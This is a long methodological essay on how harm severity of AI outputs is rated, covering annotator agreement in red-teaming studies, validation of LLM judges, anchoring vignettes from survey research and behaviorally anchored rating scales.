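Appen, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, has applied one five-level harm scale to eight models. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested the first four, which accept both text and images, with 726 prompts each, designed to elicit harmful answers. Seventeen annotators, who did not know which model they were grading, rated the 2,904 responses from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). Each level had a one-line definition, such as "significant harm with long-lasting consequences" for level 4. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.80 overall, but it ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's responses to 0.82 for GPT-4o's.

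Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same prompts to the four successor models, and twelve annotators added 34,848 ratings. Their results for all eight releases show how much depends on the coefficient:

| Model | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Of which stock refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 81% | 63 points |
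| Qwen Omni | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 66% | 40 points |
| Qwen VL Plus | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 61% | 31 points |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 38% | 2 points |
| Pixtral Large | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 45% | 1 point |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 81% | 1 point |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 89% | 13 points |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 73% | under 1 point |

For Claude Sonnet 3.5, a vendor could truthfully report agreement of 0.96 and a critic 0.28. Most disagreements were between neighboring levels, and one annotator almost never gave a 1 where another gave a 5.

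Rarity does not fully explain the low alphas. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same share of ratings at the lowest level, yet their alphas are 0.94 and 0.36. Refusals probably account for much of the difference. Annotators marked stock refusals such as "I can't help with that" separately from other harmless answers, and the researchers' charts of disagreement treat refusals as level 0. If the alpha calculations do the same, GPT-4o's ratings are spread over several levels, while nearly 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's are at level 1.

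The figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5 fit this explanation. With 89% of its ratings at the lowest level, two ratings picked at random would match about 80% of the time, but the reported exact agreement is 64%. Counting a refusal and a harmless answer as a mismatch could explain the gap, but so could defining "exact agreement" as every annotator giving the same rating.

If refusals did count as a separate level, part of the measured disagreement is not about severity. In the first study, more than half of the disagreements about Claude Sonnet 3.5 were over whether a harmless response was a refusal. Van Doren and Ford attributed the model's low alpha to its high refusal rate, but according to the later counts, GPT-4o, which had the highest alpha, refused far more often. The two papers also give different alphas for the same model, 0.53 and 0.28, apparently from the same ratings, so alphas are hard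 to compare unless the exact method is reported.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft study of harms to people with disabilities, found a pattern closer to that of raters A and B. The researchers wrote 175 prompts in twelve harm categories, and four annotators with experience of disability rated the harmfulness of every prompt from 1 to 5. The annotators also judged each prompt mild, moderate or severe on three dimensions: how urgently someone would have to respond, the legal consequences, and the harm to the person. Alpha was 0.63 for harmfulness and 0.43 to 0.56 for the severity dimensions.

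Two annotators ranked the twelve categories almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, even though one's median harmfulness rating was 2 and the other's was 4. They apparently agreed on which categories were worse but used the numbers differently. However, the correlation compares category averages, and averaging over at least ten prompts per category cancels much of the disagreement about single prompts. The correlation is therefore little evidence of how well people could grade outputs one at a time, as a content filter must.

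Agreement was worse on the responses. Two annotators labeled each of 525 responses from three models as harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 143. Kappa averaged 0.31 and was only 0.09 for responses that frame disability through pity or glorification. After a fifth rater settled the disputes, the harm rate rose from 17.5% of the agreed cases to 23.6% of all cases, but the ranking of the three models stayed the same.

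Agreement was highest in a study of harmful programming requests. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) asked 70 models for help with such things as ransomware and copyright infringement. Three of the researchers then labeled 1,000 responses on four levels: the model refuses, refuses but offers harmless information, answers with a warning, or simply answers. They had first discussed the labels, extended the definitions and chosen examples. Alpha was 0.95, and no response received three different labels. Most disagreements arose because someone overlooked a short warning in a long response, or because refusals were hard to distinguish from harmless answers.

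These four levels measure how far a model complied. A response with working ransomware and one with a tool for removing a watermark would both get the top level if neither carried a warning. The study shows that people can agree almost perfectly on a four-level scale of compliance, but not that they can agree as well on how bad the consequences would be.

### What could explain the spread

The number of levels on a scale explains little of the variation in agreement. Exact agreement usually falls as levels are added, because raters have more ways to differ. But Kim and colleagues' annotators reached only 0.31 on a yes-or-no question and 0.43 to 0.56 on three levels, while Al-Kaswan and colleagues reached 0.95 on four.

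Agreement seems to depend more on what the definitions ask raters to judge. A rater can see whether a response contains a warning, but can only guess whether it would do "significant harm with long-lasting consequences". Tonneau and colleagues' data give this explanation mixed support. They defined violent hate speech by explicit features such as calls for physical harm. Across eight languages, kappa averaged 0.67 for separating violent from non-violent hate and 0.47 for separating hateful, offensive and neutral tweets. In samples from four English-speaking countries, agreement was lower on the violence task, averaging 0.49 compared with 0.57 on the three-way task.

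Preparing annotators probably improves agreement, though a written definition alone may not. In the 2017 study, 56 people rated tweets about refugees. One group applied Twitter's definition of hateful conduct and the other gave personal opinions, and alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 in both groups. For *HateDay* (2024), annotators labeled practice batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.82 for yes-or-no labels from annotators who had detailed guidelines and training. These studies differ in many other ways, so they can't show how much of the difference in agreement came from training.

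Of the factors that may affect agreement, the mix of outputs has the clearest evidence. In Appen's first study, alpha ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 across models, even though the annotators, prompts and scale were the same. The mix could also make agreement look higher during annotator practice than in actual use. Tonneau and colleagues took the practice posts for *HateDay* from existing hate-speech datasets, where hate is common. Hateful tweets made up only 0.29% of their representative sample, and their overall kappa was 0.50. A vendor that measures agreement on hand-picked clear cases would get an inflated score for the same reason.

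### Language models as raters

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with people's. The conclusions they can draw depend on which part of the severity scale the comparison covers.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp et al., 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade AI counselors in simulated therapy conversations. The judge rated the severity of each conversation from 1 to 5, and a rating of 2 or above counted as a failure. To validate the judge, two experts labeled 100 conversations as harmful or not. After neutral verdicts were removed, the judge agreed with one expert on 86.8% of conversations (kappa 0.33) and with the other on 80.0% (kappa 0.39). Kappa between the judge and the experts' combined verdict was 0.34. The paper calls this strong alignment, but by the usual convention, which it also cites, these kappas are only "fair".

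The published precision and recall imply that the first expert labeled 82 of 91 conversations harmful, and that the judge labeled only 4 of the other 9 harmless. They also imply that the second expert labeled 67 of 90 harmful, and that the judge labeled 9 of the other 23 harmless. A judge that labeled every conversation harmful would have agreed with the first expert 90% of the time, more often than the actual judge did. The validation therefore shows that the judge catches most harm, but it gives little reason to trust the judge on harmless conversations.

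It also leaves the upper levels untested. If the judge swapped every 2 with a 5, none of these figures would change. This matters because Lee and colleagues' method uses the full scale to find the most severe conversation for each type of harm.

A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave even less support. It regraded the counselors' individual turns as harmful or not and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 41% to 62% of them, depending on the counselor model. For five of the eight counselors, the rate was not statistically distinguishable from 50%. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in the counselors' behavior. That could explain why some counselors were harder to grade than others, but both judges read the same turns, so at least one of them must have been wrong about each turn they disagreed on.

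*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. GPT-4o scored the severity of the intended harm in 3,801 pairs of images and text from 0 to 10. Scores of 1 to 3 stand for minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 for irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 for lethal or catastrophic harm. Thirty-five human annotators labeled 20 samples each, and the kappa between their majority vote and GPT-4o's severity level was 0.90. If the comparison used four bands (these three and "no harm"), as the name "severity level" suggests, this is good evidence that GPT-4o can place requests in broad bands, but not that it can distinguish a 7 from a 10.

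The kappa of 0.85 for the harmfulness of responses, by contrast, measures agreement on relative rankings. The researchers converted GPT-4o's scores to rankings because they considered absolute scores prone to bias. The result shows that GPT-4o usually agrees with people about which of two responses is worse. Rater B from the worked example, who scores every output one level too high, would still pass such a test perfectly. But the benchmark's "Average Harm Severity" uses the absolute scores, which this test did not validate.

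A better test would estimate how strict a judge is separately from how well it orders outputs. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) did this for hate speech. It used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment is insulting or calls for violence. Nine language models answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments. Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted a Rasch model, a statistical model that separates how hateful a comment is from how readily each rater gives high ratings.

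Scores derived from the models' ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as scores derived from people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But all nine models flagged hateful features more readily than the median human rater. They also applied the general label "hate speech" broadly and interpreted the most serious questions, on dehumanization, violence and genocide, more literally than people did.

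Some models' ratings also depended on an irrelevant detail, the order of the questions. Reversing the order cut the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose a higher rating over the next lower one by almost half. Three other models showed a smaller but significant shift. These four scored lowest of the nine models on a general capability index, so more capable models may be less prone to this problem.

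Sachdeva and Boudol also found that raters can agree on a scale whose levels do not work as intended. On a sound scale, each step up should require a more hateful comment than the step before. For the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models' steps were out of order, which usually means raters seldom use some of the middle levels. Alpha for the violence question was still 0.76. An auditor who looked only at alpha would conclude that all five levels worked, though the models may have used only two or three.

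### Whether disagreement is error or a real difference

Researchers disagree about what to do when human raters differ. One view is that each output has a correct level under the written rules, and a rater who chooses another level has made a mistake. Tonneau and colleagues argue that platforms can minimize such errors with several independent reviews, targeted training and clear guidelines. *HateDay* likewise instructed its annotators to follow extensive guidelines strictly. The practical case for this approach is strong, because a filter must either block an output or let it through, and users should not be treated differently depending on who did the rating.

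The opposing view is that people with different experiences can see different amounts of harm in the same output without any of them misreading it. Kim and colleagues cite *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that people rate harm to a social group as more severe when they are close to that group. They also report that, in their own data, the categories each annotator rated highest matched that person's experience of disability. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical rankings of harm categories, unless "categories" here means types of disability.

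Kim and colleagues also argue that vague guidelines did not cause the disagreement, because annotators using the same rubric mostly agreed about physical harm and stereotyping but disagreed about pity and erasure (ignoring a disability where it is relevant). However, vague guidelines could still be the cause, since one rubric can be precise about physical harm and vague about pity. The evidence is also thin, because the category for pity and glorification has only eleven prompts, and four annotators are too few to separate differences between groups from differences between individuals.

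Agreement after training may show only that raters have learned one particular definition. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators relabeled existing hate-speech datasets under a new definition. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.54 in English, 0.65 in Greek and 0.74 in French, but their labels generally matched the original ones poorly. The French annotators agreed with each other the most and with the original labels the least. Two vendors could likewise train their raters equally well and have high agreement inside each company but low agreement between them.

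Settling a disagreement between raters can also mean choosing whose judgment counts. The fifth rater in Kim and colleagues' study had tested AI systems for harm but had no personal experience of disability. This rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the type of harm.

The two views suit different tasks. When an auditor checks whether a vendor has applied its published scale, the auditor can reasonably treat departures from the written rules as errors. When a vendor decides what the scale should say, stable differences between groups are evidence about who is harmed and how badly, and a majority vote would hide them. Publishing the spread of ratings for each output, for example that most raters chose level 2 and a quarter chose level 4, would serve both purposes. This might be possible even when individual ratings are too sensitive to release, as Kim and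 colleagues judged theirs to be.

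## Anchoring vignettes and what survey studies show about them

Companies usually try to train raters to use a scale in the same way. Survey researchers have also tried measuring differences in how people use a scale and correcting for them afterwards. They do this with anchoring vignettes, short fixed cases that every respondent grades on the same scale as their own situation. Different grades for the same case suggest that people are using the scale differently.

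### The same answer scale in different countries

People in different countries, or even different regions, can mean different things by the same survey answer. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, cite the economist Amartya Sen's comparison of Indian states. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity in India, but its people report by far the most illness. Bihar has poor medical facilities and low longevity, but its people report very little illness. A ranking based on self-reported illness would wrongly show Bihar as healthier than Kerala.

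King and colleagues' main example is political efficacy, or how much say people have in government. In a June 2002 survey for the World Health Organization, 430 people in two provinces of China and 551 people in three provinces of Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, even though Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

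Respondents also answered the same question about five fictional people. All five lack clean drinking water, but they differ in political influence. Alison, who has the most influence, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is about to win. Moses, who has the least, can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares and "suffers in silence". Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than Moses.

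Correcting with the vignettes reversed the ranking. A standard model that accounted for age, sex and education put the Chinese respondents 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexican ones, while the model with vignettes put them 0.36 below. The Chinese respondents had less say but rated it higher because they had lower standards for what counted as "a little" or "a lot".

There was no independent measure of political efficacy, so the main reason to believe the corrected ranking is that it fits what people already knew about the two countries. King and colleagues' survey of eyesight in China and Slovakia provides a better check, because some respondents also took an eye-chart test. The Slovaks had better eyesight on the test. On average, they saw as well at 6 meters as a person with normal vision would at 8.0 meters, compared with 10.8 meters for the Chinese respondents. The two countries'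 uncorrected answers differed by only 0.01 standard deviations. After the correction, Chinese eyesight was 0.46 standard deviations worse, which matches the direction of the eye-chart result. The chart uses different units, so it can't show whether the correction was the right size.

### Turning vignette ratings into positions

The researcher first writes several vignettes that differ on a single dimension and puts them in order. Each respondent grades their own situation and all the vignettes, using the same answer options. The researcher then replaces each respondent's grade for their own situation with its position among that respondent's vignette grades.

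Suppose there are three vignettes, which a respondent grades $z_1 < z_2 < z_3$, and the respondent's own answer is $y$. The position $C$ is then

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y < z_1 \\ 2 & \text{if } y = z_1 \\ 3 & \text{if } z_1 < y < z_2 \\ 4 & \text{if } y = z_2 \\ 5 & \text{if } z_2 < y < z_3 \\ 6 & \text{if } y = z_3 \\ 7 & \text{if } y > z_3. \end{cases}$$

In general, $J$ vignettes give $2J + 1$ positions.

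To apply this to harm severity, let the vignettes be AI outputs with mild, moderate and severe harm, and let $y$ be the level a vendor gives to another output. Suppose vendors A and B both rate an output 4 on a scale from 0 to 7. A rates the three vignettes 1, 3 and 5, so its 4 falls between moderate and severe, at position 5. B rates them 4, 5 and 7, so its 4 matches its rating of the mild vignette, at position 2.

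If the two 4s are for different outputs, A's output is more severe. If both vendors rated the same output, they disagree about its severity even though their numbers match, because A rates it worse than the moderate case and B rates it no worse than the mild one.

The vignette grades determine a position for every level on each vendor's scale:

| Level | Position on A's scale | Position on B's scale |
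|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 |

A's levels cover all seven positions. B's levels 0 to 3 all fall at position 1, so these vignettes don't show how B distinguishes between its four mildest levels. Adding vignettes that B would rate 1 or 2 would help. King and colleagues point out that vignettes are useful only where they divide up the answers. They typically used five to seven vignettes but found that two or three well-chosen ones gave much of the benefit.

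Recoding can't add detail that a scale lacks. With vignettes at three different levels, a four-level scale such as safe, low, medium and high can cover at most four of the seven positions. The positions are also only ordinal, like the levels they replace.

### Estimating the boundaries between levels

King and colleagues also developed a statistical version that estimates each rater's boundaries between levels. They explain the idea with a survey in which people say whether they are children, young adults, middle-aged or elderly. In a country with low life expectancy, "elderly" might start at 40. An analyst who knew each respondent's boundaries could convert the answers into age ranges.

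Under the model's assumptions, everyone has an actual level on a continuous scale and perceives it correctly on average, with some random error. People then choose an answer by comparing what they perceive with their own boundaries between answers, which can vary with characteristics such as country, age and education. A high self-rating could therefore mean either a high actual level or low boundaries. Vignettes make it possible to distinguish the two because their actual levels are the same for everyone. If people in one country rate the vignettes higher, the model's estimates of their boundaries are lower.

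In the efficacy survey, the boundary between "no say at all" and "little say" was about 1.06 standard deviations lower in China than in Mexico. The model estimated a level for each of the five vignettes without constraining their order, and the estimates matched the order the researchers expected, from 1.28 for Alison down to 0.62 for Moses.

King and colleagues give a simpler version for continuous scores, which assumes that raters only shift or stretch the scale and make no random errors. If the mild vignette is set at 0 and the severe one at 1, an output's actual level is

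$$\mu = \frac{y - z_{\text{mild}}}{z_{\text{severe}} - z_{\text{mild}}}.$$

A's output is then at $(4-1)/(5-1) = 0.75$ and B's is at $(4-4)/(7-4) = 0$. If the assumption holds, the moderate vignette should have the same value for both vendors, but it is at 0.50 for A and 0.33 for B. Rounding to whole levels could explain the gap, or the two scales might differ by more than a shift and a stretch. An auditor would need more vignettes to find out.

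In surveys, hundreds of people each rate a few vignettes. An AI audit would have only a few vendors, so each rating system would have to grade many vignettes to give equally precise estimates.

### Ties and misordered vignettes

The recoding rule gives a single position whenever a rater grades the vignettes in the expected order without ties, but many raters give tied or out-of-order grades. King and Wand (2006) developed methods for analyzing such grades in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, and Wand, King and Lau explain these methods in *anchors*, a guide to their software.

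A tie between vignettes makes an output's position ambiguous only when the output gets the same rating as the tied vignettes. Suppose a vendor rates both the mild and the moderate vignette "medium" and the severe one "high". An output rated "low" is still at position 1, but one rated "medium" could be at position 2, 3 or 4. Misordered vignettes can leave an even wider range. If a vendor rates the mild, moderate and severe vignettes 1, 5 and 3, an output rated 4 is between mild and moderate but also above severe, so it could be anywhere from position 3 to position 7.

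Both problems are common. Wand and colleagues use a survey in which 3,500 people graded six vignettes about political freedom. Only 773 of them used more than one answer and never contradicted the expected order, while 233 gave all six vignettes the same answer. The expected order was part of the problem. When the researchers swapped two pairs of neighboring vignettes in that order, the 773 rose to 1,246.

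One of those pairs was Kay, who criticizes the government in newspapers and expects no reprisal, and Michael, who speaks his mind although he knows criticism is frowned upon. The researchers had expected people to rate Kay as freer, but 32% rated Michael as freer, 24% rated Kay as freer and the rest rated them equally. Experts who write vignettes for AI harm could also misjudge the order of their vignettes, so they should test it on other people first.

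An analyst also has to decide what to do with raters whose position is uncertain. Wand and colleagues describe four options:

- leave these raters out
- divide each one equally among the possible positions
- estimate the likeliest positions from the rater's characteristics
- concentrate the uncertain cases in as few positions as possible, as a worst case

The four options gave quite different results when Wand and colleagues compared East Asia with Oceania. An auditor should therefore choose one before seeing any vendor's ratings, so that no one can pick the most flattering result.

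A classifier that misorders two vignettes will usually do so every time, whereas a person may misorder them through carelessness. In Fasching and Lelkes's study, Claude and OpenAI's endpoint disagreed about whether friendly sentences with a slur were worse than some hostile ones. If an auditor used both kinds of sentence as vignettes, one of the two systems would misorder them whichever order the auditor chose as correct.

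### Two assumptions and the studies that tested them

Comparing people's answers in an ordinary survey requires assuming that everyone uses the answer scale in the same way. Vignettes remove the need for that assumption but require new ones. Wand (2013) derives them for the recoding method in *Credible Comparisons Using Interpersonally Incomparable Data*. King and colleagues name two of these assumptions in their original paper.

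Response consistency means that a rater uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the ratings the vignettes are meant to correct. It fails if, for example, people require more influence to rate themselves as having "a lot of say" than to rate a stranger that way.

Vignette equivalence means that all raters perceive the same level in a vignette, apart from random error. King and colleagues found that this assumption could fail when they considered asking how healthy someone is who can run 20 kilometers. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only 5 kilometers.

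Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both assumptions using self-ratings and objective measures of cognitive and physical functioning among older people in England. If two groups have the same measured health but rate themselves differently, the gap suggests that they use the scale differently when rating themselves. The researchers could then check whether the groups' vignette ratings showed the same difference.

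The data contradicted both assumptions for both kinds of functioning. A weaker test, which relied on fewer assumptions of its own, did not reject response consistency for cognition. In an earlier version of the paper, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2009) concluded that the results cast "some doubt" on the method, at least for these kinds of functioning.

This is a serious result, but it is compatible with the eyesight survey. That survey showed that the correction moved the comparison between two countries in the right direction, while the English study tested whether the assumptions hold exactly. A correction can be better than none even if its assumptions are imperfect. The stricter English test also depends on objective measures that capture everything relevant. If a mobility test missed pain, for instance, a real difference in health could look like a difference in how people use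 the scale.

An auditor of AI harm ratings therefore can't assume the correction works and should test it wherever an objective measure exists. One possible measure is Scale AI's question about what a user would still have to supply to cause harm. Many harms, such as humiliation, have no comparable measure.

King and colleagues recommended that respondents rate themselves first and the vignettes second. Later experiments in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* favored the reverse order because the vignettes help people understand the question. In the same experiments, people gave inconsistent and less informative answers when they compared themselves directly with the vignettes instead of rating each separately. It is unclear whether this applies to language models, because part of the difficulty for people is keeping all the vignettes in mind at once.

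*A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* examines whether individuals within a single country, Qatar, use response scales differently. Annotators at one company could differ in the same way, so a vendor that uses human annotators should have each of them grade the vignettes. A single set of grades for the whole company could hide large differences between strict and lenient annotators.

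### What vignettes for AI outputs would look like

A vignette for AI harm would be a fixed request and response, with whatever context a rater needs to judge them. The vignettes in a set should share a topic, just as Alison and Moses both lack clean water, and differ only in how harmful they are. For account theft, the mild response might explain in general terms how fraudulent emails trick people. The moderate response might contain a convincing fraudulent email, and the severe one might add a working copy of a named bank's login page.

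Each type of harm would need its own set of vignettes, because the method assumes a single dimension. Microsoft's four categories would need at least twelve vignettes, three per set. Even then, the vignettes' positions would not show whether a severe violence vignette is worse than a severe self-harm one.

An independent panel should first grade the vignettes to check their order of severity. The vendor's normal rating system should then grade them with the same settings it uses for ordinary outputs. The method suits scales meant to measure severity, not confidence scores like OpenAI's.

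Response consistency is most obviously at risk if a model has seen the vignettes in training. Suppose vendor B's system learns to rate them 1, 3 and 5 but still grades everything else as before. An output that it rates 4 would move from position 2 to position 5, although neither the output nor B's rating of it has changed. B's corrected ratings would then be less accurate than its uncorrected ones. An auditor could check for this by adding new vignettes of similar severity and seeing whether B grades them as it grades the old ones.

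Consistency can also fail without a leak. In Fasching and Lelkes's study, Mistral Large's cut-off for flagging a sentence varied with the group the sentence was about. If its boundaries between severity levels vary in the same way, vignettes about one group would give the wrong correction for outputs about another. Vignettes are also short and simple, while real outputs can run to several pages, with the harmful part hard to spot in the middle.

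Grading several vignettes in one prompt is also risky, because an earlier severity score might pull the next one toward it. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' answers after hints that contained a high or a low number. In all but 11 of 162 comparisons, the answers differed in the same direction as the hints. Each vignette should therefore get a separate prompt. A vendor could also put vignettes with their correct levels in the judge's instructions. That might make judges more alike, but the vendor could no longer use those vignettes to measure how the judge uses the scale on its own.

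Small wording changes may also matter. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gave language models questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Their answers sometimes changed with the spelling of "organisation" or the capitalisation of "God", and the models could not reliably spread probabilities over ten-point scales. In Fasching and Lelkes's tests, models' hate-speech ratings held steady across prompts, but testing each vignette in several wordings would still be a simple precaution.

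Vignette equivalence fails if a rating system misses what makes a case harmful. Suppose a classifier overlooks a veiled threat and gives the severe vignette a low level. Recoding would then move other outputs up, some of them to position 7, as if the classifier's scale were lenient. But the low level would come from the classifier's inability to recognize veiled threats, which adjusting its scale wouldn't fix.

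One search of arXiv, a repository of research papers, found no study that used anchoring vignettes to correct language models' ratings. Two recent papers come close. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gives people and language models the same descriptions of fictional people, but does so to compare the two groups' social biases. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) writes one statement for each point on a five-point scale, from "Terrible" to "Excellent", as a reference for placing models' survey answers on the scale. The statements have preset scores, so they can't show how a particular rater would grade them.

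Sachdeva and Boudol's analysis of hate-speech ratings shows that the underlying statistical idea can work with LLM judges, but it relied on thousands of comments. It is still unclear whether a dozen vignettes could be enough.

### Where scale use ends and disagreement about values begins

Vignettes can correct where a rater puts the boundaries between levels, but not the order in which the rater ranks outputs. As long as the rater has graded the vignettes in the expected order, recoding never puts an output with a higher level below one with a lower level. If two vendors rank the same outputs in opposite orders, recoding may turn one of the rankings into a tie, but it can't reverse either one.

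*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how much disagreement of this kind there can be. The researchers surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. Each participant saw 33 scenarios, such as a post that describes people from a certain country as insects, and said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers averaged the two amounts to measure severity.

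To make the amounts comparable, the researchers rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 550,000. This removes much of the difference between people who name small sums and people who name large ones. The countries still ranked the harms differently. The correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. For 18 of the 66 harms, the highest and lowest country rankings were at least 33 places apart. With 1 as the most severe rank, types of mass-scale harm, such as terrorism, had a median rank of 15 in Egypt and 42 in Turkey.

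Some of this variation is probably noise, since each harm received only about 100 ratings per country. The rescaling also treats the worst item on each person's list as equally severe, even though people saw different random halves of the full list. King and colleagues criticize a similar method, in which respondents choose their own extreme examples, because it often makes answers less reliable.

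The remaining disagreement may come from differences in knowledge rather than values. Jiang and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know the consequences of anorexia may see an image of it as just showing a "skinny" person. That person and a doctor could have the same values but perceive different amounts of harm, which would violate vignette equivalence. Before concluding that two raters have different values, an auditor could explain the likely consequences to both and ask them to grade the case again.

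The survey also suggests that the gaps between severity levels can be very unequal. On a five-point scale of how upsetting each scenario was, participants in the United States rated child exploitation imagery 1.9 times as high on average as "engagement abuse", such as clickbait. Measured in money, the average was almost 15 times as high. Vignette positions have the same limitation as the five-point scale, because outputs slightly worse and vastly worse than the most severe vignette both get the top position. A set for dangerous capabilities would therefore need vignettes close to the worst outputs a model could plausibly produce.

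Countries agreed most about the harms at the top and bottom of the ranking and least about those in the middle. This is partly a statistical effect, since a harm in the middle can move up or down. But it is a problem for content filters, because their cut-offs often lie in the middle. Microsoft's default, for example, blocks content rated medium or higher. Vendors most need a shared reference point there, but people are most likely to disagree about where a moderate vignette belongs in the order. An auditor who uses one should report how many raters placed it out of order, alongside the corrected severity ratings.

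## Scales whose levels are defined by described behavior

A behaviorally anchored rating scale (BARS) gives concrete examples for each level, and a rater decides which examples a new case most resembles. The examples are meant to prevent differences in how raters use the scale, whereas anchoring vignettes correct the ratings afterward.

Industrial psychologists developed these scales for grading employees. Older scales offered only numbers or adjectives, and decades of research found their ratings unreliable and too lenient. Many scholars blamed their lack of guidance, according to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of research on job appraisal in the United States.

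### How to build the scale

Smith and Kendall introduced the method in 1963. It has five steps:

1. People who know the job describe specific incidents of good and bad work.
2. The researchers group the incidents into dimensions, such as planning or dealing with customers.
3. A second group of people receives the incidents in mixed order, without seeing the original grouping, and assigns each one to a dimension. This step is called retranslation, because it resembles checking a translation by having someone else translate it back.
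4. The researchers drop the incidents that the second group placed differently.
5. Judges rate how good or bad each remaining incident is. The average rating becomes the incident's position on the scale, and the researchers keep only incidents on which the judges' ratings were close together.

Collecting incidents can take a lot of work, and one project on military officers gathered more than 3,000. The finished scales usually have five to nine levels. In a 1980 review, Landy and Farr found that reliability does not improve beyond five levels and drops with fewer than three or more than nine. If that holds for AI outputs, Microsoft's eight levels are within the workable range but probably add little reliability over five.

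### A worked example for bad medical advice

Suppose several AI vendors want a shared five-level scale for bad medical advice. They ask doctors, nurses and pharmacists to describe chatbot answers that could harm someone who followed them. They also collect incidents of misinformation, harassment and privacy violations.

Twenty judges then sort the mixed incidents into the four categories. The vendors keep an incident if at least 16 judges put it in its original category. Twenty other judges rate the surviving medical incidents from 1 (trivial) to 5 (likely to be fatal), and the vendors keep those with a standard deviation below 0.75. The results might look like this:

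| Draft anchor | Judges who chose "medical advice" | Average level | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises that vitamin C will cure a cold | 19 of 20 | 1.1 | 0.3 | Anchor for level 1 |
| Tells a user to go running on a freshly sprained ankle | 20 of 20 | 2.0 | 0.4 | Anchor for level 2 |
| Tells a user whose wrist is probably broken to rest it and skip the X-ray | 20 of 20 | 3.1 | 0.5 | Anchor for level 3 |
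| Recommends slightly more of a painkiller than the packet allows | 20 of 20 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Dropped |
| Tells a user with a fever and a spreading skin infection to wait a week before seeing a doctor | 20 of 20 | 3.9 | 0.5 | Anchor for level 4 |
| Claims that doctors are hiding a herbal cure for cancer | 11 of 20 | – | – | Dropped |
| Tells a user to treat their cancer with herbs instead of the surgery their doctor recommended | 19 of 20 | 4.8 | 0.4 | Anchor for level 5 |

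The claim about a hidden cancer cure fails retranslation because nine judges call it misinformation. Medical advice and misinformation are both reasonable readings, since the claim is about medicine but gives no advice. If the vendors kept it, one rater could grade a similar answer on the medical scale and another on the misinformation scale. They replace it with an answer that tells a particular patient to refuse surgery, which 19 of 20 judges recognize as medical advice.

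The painkiller answer passes retranslation but fails on spread. Ten judges rated it 2 and ten rated it 4. It is a poor anchor for level 3 despite its average of 3.0, because no judge gave it a 3. The judges probably made different assumptions about how long the user would keep taking the dose. The vendors could write two new incidents, one about a single dose and one about a month of daily doses, and test both.

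An auditor could also use these results and repeat the sorting and rating with new judges. When several vendors share a scale, the judges should come from all of them, and the vendors should compare each company's averages. If one company's judges rate the skin infection 2.9 on average and everyone else's rate it 4.1, the judges do not yet interpret the anchor the same way at every company, even if the overall spread is acceptable.

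### What studies of workplace appraisal found

Supporters of behaviorally anchored rating scales (BARS) expected the example behaviors to give raters a common standard, help them notice what was relevant and make ratings less subjective. Some early results were encouraging. In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (1975), 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates on anchored scales, on the same scales without the anchors, and on scales for personal traits. The anchored scales did somewhat better on three of four measures.

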